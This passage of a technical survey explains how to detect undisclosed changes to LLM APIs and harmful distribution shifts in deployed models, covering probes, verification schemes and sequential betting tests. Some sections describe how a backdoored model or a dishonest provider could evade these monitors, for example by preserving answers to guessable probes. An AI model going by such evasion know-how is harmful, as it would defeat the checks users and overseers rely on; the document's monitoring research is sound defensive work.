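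Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of calculation stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. If a provider used such software on fixed hardware, any difference at temperature 0 would prove that something had changed, without the need for statistics. In practice, providers mix chips and software, so a test has to allow for some harmless variation.

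### Tracking log probabilities

Some services return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. They also fluctuate from one request to the next, but around a stable average. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the study behind the 189-endpoint survey, describes a test based on those averages:

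1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with its log probabilities. Repeat this N times.
2. Do the same at a later date.
3. List every token that appears in any of the responses. If a response leaves one out, give that token the lowest log probability in the response, since its true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's log probability over the earlier responses and over the later ones.
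5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, and average these differences over all m tokens on the list:

```
S = (1/m) × Σ |average before − average after|
```

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 at first and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.11 later. The absolute differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, so their mean, S, is 0.06.

To find out whether 0.06 is unusual, the tester runs a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the early and late responses are interchangeable. The tester mixes all the responses, splits them at random into two groups of N, calculates S again and repeats this many times. If only three of 1,000 random splits give an S of 0.06 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the model has probably changed. The test makes few assumptions about how the noise is distributed.

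A one-letter prompt could reveal a change in how a model writes code, for example, because further training usually alters all of a model's weights, and training on one subject affects answers on others. Of the 16 prompts tested, the longest, at 33 tokens, was only about one percentage point more accurate than the letter "x".

### How small a change the test can detect

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange. It produces 58 altered versions of a model, some of them barely different from the original. The alterations are training the model further on between 1 and 512 example conversations, training it with a lighter method called LoRA, deleting between about 0.1% and 100% of its weights, and adding random noise to the weights. The researchers used five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, which made 290 versions.

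The researchers compared log probability tracking with two other methods. Model Equality Testing, developed by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares whole answers. It counts the positions at which two answers match and checks whether answers from different dates are less alike than answers from the same date. The second is a multiple-choice test of 100 algebra questions, similar to a 2023 comparison of ChatGPT versions.

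The AUC measures a method's accuracy. It is the probability that the method gives a higher score to a comparison of the original model with an altered one than to a comparison of the original with itself. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | Requests per round | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | One letter, one token of output | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
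| Algebra questions | 100 questions, five tokens each | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, 50 tokens each | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap, so the difference in their overall accuracy could be due to chance, but their costs differ by a factor of more than 2,000. Log probability tracking was also better at finding very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when 0.1% of the weights were missing, while the algebra questions needed about 6% missing and Model Equality Testing needed half. Log probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary training. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA training, which moves the weights much less. In one model, a single LoRA step moved them about 1/3,000 as far as an ordinary step.

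The costs are for one round an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But each test in the benchmark used ten rounds from each version, so a monitor that costs 14 cents a year needs about ten hours after a change to collect as much evidence.

### What the survey of 189 endpoints found

For the survey, the researchers compared each 24 hours of responses with the previous 24 hours. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. The survey was therefore far less sensitive than the benchmark and would almost certainly have missed a single training step.

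The 37 suspected changes amount to 0.86 per endpoint per year. Chutes had 11, Fireworks nine and Nebius seven. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, although at the average rate they would have had about six. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial. On a Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests that the endpoint was displaying the same output differently.

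The researchers wrote to Lambda and Nebius, which declined to give details, and to xAI and Fireworks, which did not reply. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies can calculate how many of the alarms were false or how many changes the survey missed.

The method also needs log probabilities, which most services don't return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 of 710 working endpoints returned them.

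### Prompts on the border

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, introduces a method that needs only the output text. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two or more tokens are tied as the most likely output. A slight change in the model can break the tie, and the model then produces the same token every time.

The simplest case has two tokens. Let g be the gap between their scores and T the temperature. The model picks the leading token with probability p, and a small change in the model shifts the gap by δ:

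```
p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/T))
change in p             ≈ p(1 − p) × δ/T
variance of one answer  = p(1 − p)
signal² / noise²        ≈ p(1 − p) × δ²/T²
```

The last line is the square of the change divided by the variance, and it determines how many answers the tester needs. If the two tokens tie, p is one half and the ratio is δ²/(4T²), which grows without limit as the temperature falls. If one token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio goes to zero.

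With 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, the required number of answers is about 6.2 divided by the ratio. For a shift of 0.01 in the gap, this gives:

| Temperature | Answers needed at a tie | Answers needed with a gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250,000 | 310,000 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 14 million |
| 0.01 | 25 | about 10⁴⁴ |

The general formula covers any number of tokens and any small change in the weights:

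```
SNR²(h) = (1/T²) × hᵀ Jᵀ Σ(p) J h
```

Here h is the direction in which the weights move, J describes how each token's score responds to each weight, and Σ(p) describes the randomness in the choice of token. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* proves that as the temperature approaches zero, this ratio goes to zero if one token has the highest score and to infinity if two or more tie for it, apart from an exception discussed below. Ordinary prompts at temperature 0 are therefore poor at detecting small changes, although a large change can still alter which token scores highest.

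In theory, two scores almost never tie exactly, but real models produce many apparent ties, which the researchers attribute to rounding and to variation between identical requests. The noise that makes log probabilities harder to compare therefore also helps the search find border inputs. On a server without it, repeated requests at exactly temperature 0 would always return the same token, and the search would find none.

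### The B3IT procedure

In Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), the tester first sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three tries reveal both 75% of the time. The tester then collects 50 answers to each border input as a reference. To check the model later, the tester sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

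In the simplest version, the tester raises an alarm if any token appears in one set of answers and not in the other. With only three later answers per prompt, this would cause far too many false alarms. If the model is unchanged and two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same token with probability one quarter, so at least one of five such prompts would raise a false alarm about 76% of the time. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how far the token frequencies had moved and averaged this over the prompts. With an unchanged model, all five prompts would give three identical answers each in only about one test in 1,000.

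On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at $2.20 a year. The best other text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, scored 0.61 at that price and 0.88 at $67. When the change was a single training step, B3IT scored 0.87. Log probability tracking was still somewhat more accurate. B3IT's price covers 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete test every hour, so the increase from 14 cents is smaller than it seems.

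Border inputs were common. Among 131 commercial endpoints, 99 had at least one within the first 2,000 prompts, not counting endpoints where the model had to reason before answering. The researchers excluded endpoints that cost more than 50 cents per million tokens on average, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers could not observe its first token.

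In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, Chauvin points out that many services behave differently at exactly temperature 0 than just above it, though the two should be almost the same. Providers probably have special rules for zero, but he does not think these should cause such a jump, so the result remains unexplained.

In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many weights. A program that still requested the old model by name would have received answers from the new one. Two more changes, both to endpoints for the same DeepSeek model, may have been similar substitutions, since Together AI had announced one for that model a few days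 earlier.

### Changes that a probe cannot see

The low-temperature result does not hold for a change that moves all the tied scores by the same amount. If a change raises two tied scores by 0.3, the gap between them stays at zero, so δ is zero and the two tokens remain equally likely. No number of answers to that prompt will reveal the change, even if the model now answers other prompts very differently. The change is undetectable with this probe, just as a fault is undetectable from a residual it does not affect.

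*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* shows that a change to the weights in a random direction affects the gap with probability one, but the effect may be tiny. At least for small changes, a tie between two tokens responds to only one combination of the weights. In a model with billions of weights, five such probes respond to at most five combinations, and 20 log probabilities to at most 20.

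A change to a served model may be designed to escape detection. For example, someone might insert a backdoor by training the model to misbehave only when it sees a certain phrase and to answer everything else as before. The more closely its other answers match the original model's, the less a probe without that phrase will reveal. Using more probes helps detect accidental changes, but an attacker can preserve the model's answers to any probes they can guess.

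### Testing a behaviour with a tolerance

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for users who would accept a small change. The old and new models answer the same prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. The tester then checks whether the distributions of the two models' scores differ by more than a tolerance, ε.

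The test works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new prompt that the two models' scores will differ in a certain way. A small neural network, φ, chooses the bet using only the results of earlier prompts:

```
W(t) = W(t−1) × [1 + φ(old model's score) − φ(new model's score)] / exp(ε)
Raise an alarm when W(t) ≥ 1/α
```

The distance between the models is the largest average difference that any permitted φ can give. If this distance is no greater than ε, no way of betting makes the wealth grow on average, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α at 5%, the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20. The 5% limit on the probability of a false alarm holds however often the tester checks the result, whereas repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely.

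Suppose the difference between the two φ values is 0.1 on every prompt. With no tolerance, the wealth grows by 10% with each prompt and passes 20 after 32 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.05, it takes 67 prompts. With a tolerance of 0.1, the wealth shrinks and the alarm will very probably never sound.

Dividing by exp(ε) also makes the test slow to detect a late change. If the models are identical for the first 1,000 prompts and the tolerance is 0.05, the wealth falls by a factor of roughly e⁵⁰, which the tester would have to win back. Wald's test has the same problem after a long period without a change. So the betting test is better suited to checking a particular update than to watching a model for months, unless the tester restarts it regularly, with a new 5% risk of a false alarm each time.

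To study changes in toxicity, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open-weight chat models in stages. With the tolerance set to zero and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 8B. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% when both sets of answers came from the same model.

They then trained Llama 3 on ordinary tasks unrelated to toxicity, which made it more toxic. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, became more toxic than a model deliberately made less likely to refuse. With the tolerance set at 0.0038, the distance produced by a change of sampling settings alone, the test flagged all five versions every time. The detection rate fell, as it should, when the tolerance approached the true distance for each version. For one version, the test raised a false alarm in three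 of 24 runs at two tolerance settings. This is above the guaranteed limit of 5%, but with so few runs it could be chance.

In the translation experiment, the tolerance was the difference made by adding examples to the prompt, which raised Llama 3's average BLEU score (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) from 0.168 to 0.177. The test then compared Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model that scored 0.297, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 prompts. This was an easy case because Aya scored so much higher. The test raises an alarm for improvements as well as declines, so someone still has to check which has occurred.

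Using an accepted change to set the tolerance is practical, because few people could say what a distance of 0.0072 means. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test may miss isolated changes such as backdoors, and that some of the behaviours that matter most, such as deception, still lack a good scoring function.

### Objections to one-token tests

One objection is that a test can be too sensitive, since few users care about a change as small as one training step or a new chip. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* argues that any systematic change can affect reproducibility, so providers should disclose it, and that an alarm from a cheap test can prompt a fuller investigation. This seems reasonable at the survey's rate of about one alarm per endpoint per year, because a user could run a behavioural test after each one. A monitor as sensitive as the one in the benchmark might raise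 alarms much more often, and users would probably begin to ignore them.

Testing only the first token can also miss a change that appears later in the answer. A provider could save money at busy times by making the model more likely to stop early, without affecting how its answers begin. The researchers consider such changes rare. That may be true of the weights and the serving stack, but all three changes to Claude Code were in the harness. A test that sent a letter directly to the underlying model would have bypassed Claude Code's prompt and cache, so it could not have detected the length limit or the caching bug.

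Log probabilities can also miss faults in the step that picks the token, because the probabilities can be correct even when the choice is wrong. In 2025, a bug at Anthropic kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, and Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The bug went undetected for weeks. B3IT tests the chosen token, so it has a better chance of catching such a bug.

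Longer outputs cover more of a model's behavior. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, then compared features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, not just their averages. This can reveal a general change of tone that is hard to see in any single answer. But they generated 2,000 reviews from each OpenAI model, which is a lot of text for an hourly check.

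A more serious objection is that providers can recognise the probes. Hardly anyone else sends a single letter and asks for one token, so a provider could keep using the old model for such requests or return stored answers. The researchers reply that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. That risk may deter a large company, but it gives little protection against a provider that is already cheating. B3IT's border inputs are harder to guess because each tester finds their own, though requests for one token at temperature 0 would still stand out.

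Providers can also block the probes without intending to hide anything. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. This makes each probe more expensive.

### Verification with the provider's help

A provider can supply evidence with its answers that it is running the promised model. The strongest kind is a cryptographic proof, but *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 13 minutes to prove one step of a 13-billion-weight model, on top of 16 minutes of preparation. In methods that need less computation, a verifier repeats the calculation with a trusted copy of the model and allows for rounding errors.

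In TOPLOC, the provider records the 128 largest values in the network's last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form. The verifier runs the same text through the trusted copy and compares the values. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too crude to detect quantization (storing numbers less precisely to save money). A separate classifier they trained on the same kind of data detected 4-bit quantization of the weights from very few tokens, so the threshold is the main weakness.

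A deeper limitation is that the recorded values show only that the model could have processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest provider could substitute any answer, run it through the correct model afterwards and submit valid values, though this would save little computing.

Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens as well. Many servers pick a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the largest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that determines the whole sequence, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce the choice:

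```
total for a token = score + T × random number
mismatch          = verifier's largest total − total for the provider's token
```

Suppose that at temperature 1, one token has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.1, and another has 1.5 and 0.7. Their totals are 2.1 and 2.2, so an honest provider should return the second token. If it returns the first, the mismatch is 0.1, small enough to be a rounding error. A different model would produce more and larger mismatches, so the verifier averages them over many tokens.

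With an honest provider, more than 98% of tokens match the verifier's exactly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler savings, such as storing the temporary data for each conversation less precisely. On one model, the standard version of the test could detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the provider and verifier used the same hardware and software, but not when the provider might be using any of several types of chip. The method adds no work for the provider, and the verifier can check a whole answer in one pass, typically three to five times as fast as generating it.

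At temperature 0, random numbers don't affect the output, so users can run Token-DiFR on an open-weight model without a shared seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five public services for Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the reduced precision it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. The researchers therefore treat the larger differences as evidence of a different setup, not of worse quality.

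A dishonest provider could pass this kind of check, or B3IT, by running the correct model only for requests at temperature 0. Checking normal use requires the provider to accept seeds from users and reveal how it picks tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues recommend that providers of open-weight models adopt a common method for this. Only the provider of a closed model has its weights, so the provider can use Token-DiFR to find its own bugs, but customers cannot use it to check the provider.

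## When the inputs or the right answers change

A model can pass every identity test for a year and still become less accurate. Its users may start asking about different things, or the world may change so that answers that were correct last year are now wrong.

Statisticians classify these changes by which probability moves. Let x be an input and y the correct answer to it:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
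|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x), what each input means | People use a tree-identification app in winter, when the branches are bare |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each answer is | P(x given y), what each kind of case looks like | More of a clinic's patients have flu, with the usual symptoms |
| Concept shift | P(y given x) | In the pure case, P(x) | Text messages about undelivered parcels used to be genuine and are now mostly scams |

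Real changes often mix these types. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of an epidemic, which makes a disease more common while mutations alter its symptoms.

In fault diagnosis, all three count as disturbances, because no part of the system has a fault. Covariate shift and label shift affect the system through its inputs, like a gust on a wing. Pure concept shift is a more unusual disturbance because it changes which outputs are correct, and therefore the error rate, without changing the outputs themselves.

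Someone who receives a wrong answer has little reason to care whether a fault or a shift caused it, but the operator does, because going back to an earlier version can undo a fault but not a shift. The aim of monitoring also changes. Chow and Gustafsson wanted residuals that are unaffected by any disturbance, whereas someone monitoring accuracy wants to ignore only the harmless disturbances and be alerted to the rest.

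### Why unlabelled data are not enough

The direct way to measure accuracy is to compare the model's answers with labels, which are correct answers from an independent source. But labels often come late. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts the usual wait at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Many chatbot users never report whether an answer was right.

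Suppose a model diagnoses flu in every patient who coughs and in no one else. Of 100 patients at a clinic, 60 cough, and 45 of those have flu. Of the 40 who don't cough, five have flu. The model is right about the 45 who cough and have flu and the 35 who have neither, so its accuracy is 80%. The next year flu disappears, and another infection with the same cough takes its place. Again 60 patients in 100 cough, and the model diagnoses flu in all 60. It is now right only about the 40 who don't cough, so its accuracy has fallen to 40%, although the rates of coughing and of flu diagnoses haven't changed.

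No label-free monitor can detect a change in the right answers alone. Such a monitor receives only inputs and outputs, and the outputs depend only on the inputs, the model and chance. If the model and P(x) stay the same, the monitor's data have the same distribution whether or not the right answers have changed, so it will raise an alarm equally often in both cases, as with the motor's angle sensor after the first jump.

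Solozobov simulated this case using records of 1.37 million loans. When the change affected only which loans went bad, four label-free measures stayed exactly the same in every period. None of them uses loan outcomes, so this result was guaranteed and illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it.

However, changes in the world often leave a trace in the inputs. For example, the new infection might also cause a rash, or a chatbot's users might reply that an answer is out of date, which serves as a rough label. The argument applies only when no such trace reaches the monitor.

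### Estimating accuracy without labels

Accuracy can still be estimated without new labels under some assumptions about the shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that these assumptions must determine P(y given x) in the new data. Otherwise, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can't be worked out, even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs.

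Assuming covariate shift does this, provided that the new inputs are of kinds that occurred before. Suppose the share of patients who cough falls from 60% to 42%. Under covariate shift, a cough still means flu 75% of the time, and no cough still means no flu 87.5% of the time. The estimate weights these two figures by the new mix of patients:

```
accuracy = 0.42 × 0.75 + 0.58 × 0.875 ≈ 82%
```

Assuming label shift also works. In the old data, 90% of patients with flu coughed and 30% of the others did. If those rates still hold, 42% of patients will cough when 20% of them have flu:

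```
share who cough = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 42%
accuracy        = 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 74%
```

The same unlabelled records fit both calculations. If the flu season has ended, an operator who assumes covariate shift will believe that the model has gained two points when it has lost six. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right in both situations. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged P(y given x) as the common assumption in this field, so an operator can easily mistake label shift for covariate shift.

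Another approach uses the model's own confidence. If a model is 80% accurate on healthy cases, Garg and colleagues choose the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceed. If only 72% of new cases exceed it, they estimate the accuracy at 72%. On a wide range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method depends on the model becoming less confident as it becomes less accurate. At the clinic where another infection replaced flu, the model's confidence would not fall, so the estimate would still be 80%.

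### Tests on the inputs

Many operators check only whether the inputs have changed, without trying to estimate accuracy. They take one sample of inputs from a healthy period and one from the present, then use a two-sample test to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. Images and text contain too many variables to compare directly, so operators first reduce each input to a few numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of doing this and got the best results by passing the inputs through a pretrained classifier.

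The main weakness of these tests is that they raise alarms for harmless shifts, and more data makes this worse. If the share of coughing patients rises from 60% to 61%, a test with 50,000 patients in each sample will usually detect it, but under covariate shift the model's accuracy would fall by only about an eighth of a percentage point. Solozobov cites a 2022 study by Eck and colleagues of deployed supply-chain models, in which every test for a change in inputs was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

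With small samples, the tests can also miss harmful shifts. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) ran several tests on samples of 50 pictures from CIFAR-10.1, a newer version of a standard image collection. Classifiers do worse on the newer version, but one well-known two-sample test raised an alarm only 5% of the time, at a setting that allowed a 10% false alarm rate.

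### A bet on the error rate

With labels, it is possible to test for harm directly. Suppose an operator will accept an error rate of up to 10%. The tester can bet against the system, as in the test by Richter and colleagues described earlier, but now on whether each answer is wrong. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each labelled case:

```
after an error:          wealth × 2       (0.20 / 0.10)
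after a correct answer:  wealth × 8/9     (0.80 / 0.90)
raise an alarm when wealth ≥ 20
```

The ratios in brackets compare an error rate of 20% with one of 10%, so this is Wald's likelihood ratio in another form. At an error rate of exactly 10%, the bet is fair, because the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. At a lower error rate, the tester loses on average.

Someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair or losing bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who always stopped at 20 would make a profit on average. This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. Raising an alarm only when the winnings reach 20 therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

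If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.0444 per case:

```
0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(8/9) ≈ 0.0444
ln 20 / 0.0444             ≈ 67 cases
```

The real average is a few cases higher, because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

The bet is designed for an error rate of 20%, and it is poor at detecting smaller rises. When the error rate is below about 14.5%, the wealth tends to shrink, so the test will usually miss a rise to 13%. A tester could detect that rise by multiplying the wealth by 1.3 after an error and by 0.967 after a correct answer, but would need about 650 cases.

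A late change slows this test, as it does Wald's. If the error rate is 5% for the first 1,000 cases and then jumps to 20%, the tester needs about 1,740 more cases to get back to a wealth of 1. CUSUM avoids this delay, but it will eventually raise a false alarm. The tester can instead divide the initial wealth among many bets that start at different times. If the bet starting at case k receives a share of 1/[k(k + 1)], the shares add up to 1 and the 5% limit still holds. The bet that starts right after the change has about a millionth of the initial wealth, but it reaches 20 after about 380 cases, while the single bet needs about 1,800.

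Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, refined this idea for monitoring scores of the inputs. An earlier betting test took roughly nine times as long to react when the shift came after 4,000 healthy cases. After 4,000 to 8,000 healthy cases, the new method was two to five times as fast as earlier ones. They also proved that, with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the healthy period's length.

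### Dependent, late and selected labels

The 5% limit requires that, while the system is healthy, the next case has at most a 10% chance of being an error, whatever the earlier results were. Independent cases with an error rate of 10% or less meet this condition. Suppose five customers ask the same question, the model gives them all the same answer, and the tester counts five cases. If the answer is wrong, the wealth doubles five times and reaches 32. A model with an error rate of exactly 10% would have a 10% chance of a false alarm on the first question, so the tester should count the five cases as one.

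Late labels delay the alarm, but the limit still holds if the tester decides the order of the cases beforehand and waits for each label in turn. With ten labels a day, each arriving after 90 days, it would take about 97 days to detect a jump to 20%.

The limit does fail when the chance of getting a label, or getting it early, depends on whether the answer was right. Customers, for example, dispute wrong charges but rarely confirm correct ones. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, well within the limit, but errors are five times as likely as correct answers to be labelled. About 21% of the labelled cases will then be errors, and the test will typically raise a false alarm after about 60 labels. Conversely, if the true error rate is 20% but errors are only half as likely to be labelled, about 11% of the labelled cases will be errors and the wealth will usually shrink.

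Collecting more labels of the same kind does not reduce the bias. The operator can avoid it by choosing cases at random before anyone knows the outcome and obtaining a label for every one. This is expensive and sometimes impossible. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application never learns whether the applicant would have repaid the loan.

### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas turned this kind of test into a general monitor. Their quantity of interest is the risk, the average of any bounded measure of loss, such as the share of wrong answers. From labelled healthy data they calculate an upper limit on the normal risk. From labelled cases after deployment they calculate a lower limit on the current risk, one that holds at all times at once with high probability. The monitor raises an alarm when

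```
lower limit on current risk > upper limit on normal risk + tolerance
```

One simulation used 1,000 healthy cases and a tolerance of five percentage points. Uncertainty about the normal risk added about 2.5 points, so the lower limit had to exceed the measured normal error rate by about 7.5 points.

They also trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Blurring the digits or drawing a zigzag over them did little damage. Only moving the digits within the frame consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person this is perhaps the mildest change. In a second test, the classifier gave each photograph a set of possible labels designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. Of three levels of artificial fog, only the thickest consistently lowered that rate by more than the five-point tolerance.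 A two-sample test could well have raised an alarm for every one of these changes.

The method allows the error rate to drift but requires the cases to be independent. When the rate drifts, the method tracks the average risk since deployment, so it is slow to detect a rise after a long healthy period. If the error rate is 5% for 1,000 cases and then 20%, the average does not pass 10% for another 500 cases, and any alarm before then would count as false.

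*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this with fewer human labels. A second model labels many cases, and a small number of human labels corrects its bias. Suppose the second model finds errors in 12% of the cases without human labels. On the cases people also checked, it finds errors in 10% and they find errors in 15%. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17%. This estimate is right on average, however poor the second model is, as long as the cases people check are representative.

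In the language-model experiment, a small model answered questions, and each step provided one human label and 15 unlabelled cases. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average risk passed its limit at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas at about step 530. The gain was small, though a better second model increased it. In a test with increasingly noisy photographs, the risk passed its limit at step 600, and the two methods raised alarms at about steps 760 and 800. A monitor that used no human labels never raised an alarm during the experiment.

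Other recent work examines models that predict probabilities. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) tests whether a credit model's predicted odds of default still rise in step with the actual odds. This relation can hold even if a recession raises defaults among all kinds of borrowers.

### Looking for harm without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replaced the labels with a second model that predicts how large the first model's errors will be. These predictions can be poor as long as they separate the cases with large errors from the rest. The researchers use labelled healthy data to choose a threshold for the predicted error, above which most cases have large errors. After deployment, they monitor the share of cases above that threshold.

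This works best when a model is known to do badly on certain inputs and the shift makes those inputs more common. For example, one image classifier did badly on pictures of blond men, and the monitor detected when such pictures became more common.

The false-alarm limit holds if low-error cases that the monitor wrongly flags don't become more common after deployment. The researchers found only small violations of this condition in their tests. Under pure concept shift, the monitor raises no alarm because the second model uses only the inputs, so its predictions stay the same when the right answers change.

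Across thousands of artificial shifts in four tabular datasets, the monitor detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version, which tracked the average predicted error, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results are not fully comparable because the researchers scored each version against its own definition of harm.

They also tested both on US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states and to later years. The monitor found 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version found 1% of the harmful shifts. An alarm from this monitor is therefore good evidence of harm, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no harm occurred, since the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts.

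Nguyen and colleagues instead generate many slightly different versions of a model's last layer, all consistent with its training, and measure how often the original's answers differ from those of the version that disagrees with it most. If they differ much more often on new inputs than on healthy data, the training probably left the answers for those inputs uncertain. With 50 of the CIFAR-10.1 pictures, this method detected the shift 74% of the time.

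The monitor was also tested on a model that predicts which hospital patients will die within 14 days. The model's performance hardly changed in the years after its training, and the monitor raised few alarms. When a model trained on patients aged 18 to 52 was applied to older patients, its performance fell clearly, and both the monitor and the ordinary shift tests raised an alarm. On a small heart-disease dataset, the monitor's detection rate varied widely between runs. It averaged 69% with 50 patients, while one two-sample test detected the shift 98% of the time.

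### Conformal martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale is a betting test that works with almost any model. The tester first gives each labelled case a strangeness score, such as the distance between the model's prediction and the true value. Each new case then gets a p-value, the share of cases so far that are at least as strange. If it is among the strangest 3%, its p-value is about 0.03. As long as the order of the cases carries no information, which statisticians call exchangeability, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The tester bets that some values will come up more often than others:

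```
new wealth = old wealth × [1 + ε × (p − 0.5)]
```

With ε at −1, the tester bets that cases will be strange, so a p-value of 0.03 multiplies the wealth by 1.47 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. When nothing has changed, the wealth stays level on average, which makes it a martingale.

An ordinary conformal martingale reacts to any change in the scores, including an improvement. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An influx of young adults is harmless, since their risk is low and easy to predict. A much older population or a new microbe that is especially severe in children could be a problem.

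WATCH first checks for a change in the inputs. If it finds one, it gives more weight to the healthy cases that resemble the new inputs, as in the calculation for the clinic. If the weights can account for the covariate shift, the p-values should then remain evenly spread. Concept shift, or inputs unlike anything in the healthy data, should still produce an alarm.

In a test on medical spending, the mix of people changed after the first 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals contained the true value at least as often as before, so the shift was harmless. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. The researchers then simulated harmful concept shifts and compared WATCH with the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% in both:

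| Data | Average delay with WATCH (cases) | Average delay when tracking the risk (cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast on every set, but it can raise an alarm for any change in the scores that the inputs do not explain, even one that the user would tolerate. It also needs the true value for every case, so late and selected labels are a problem for it too.

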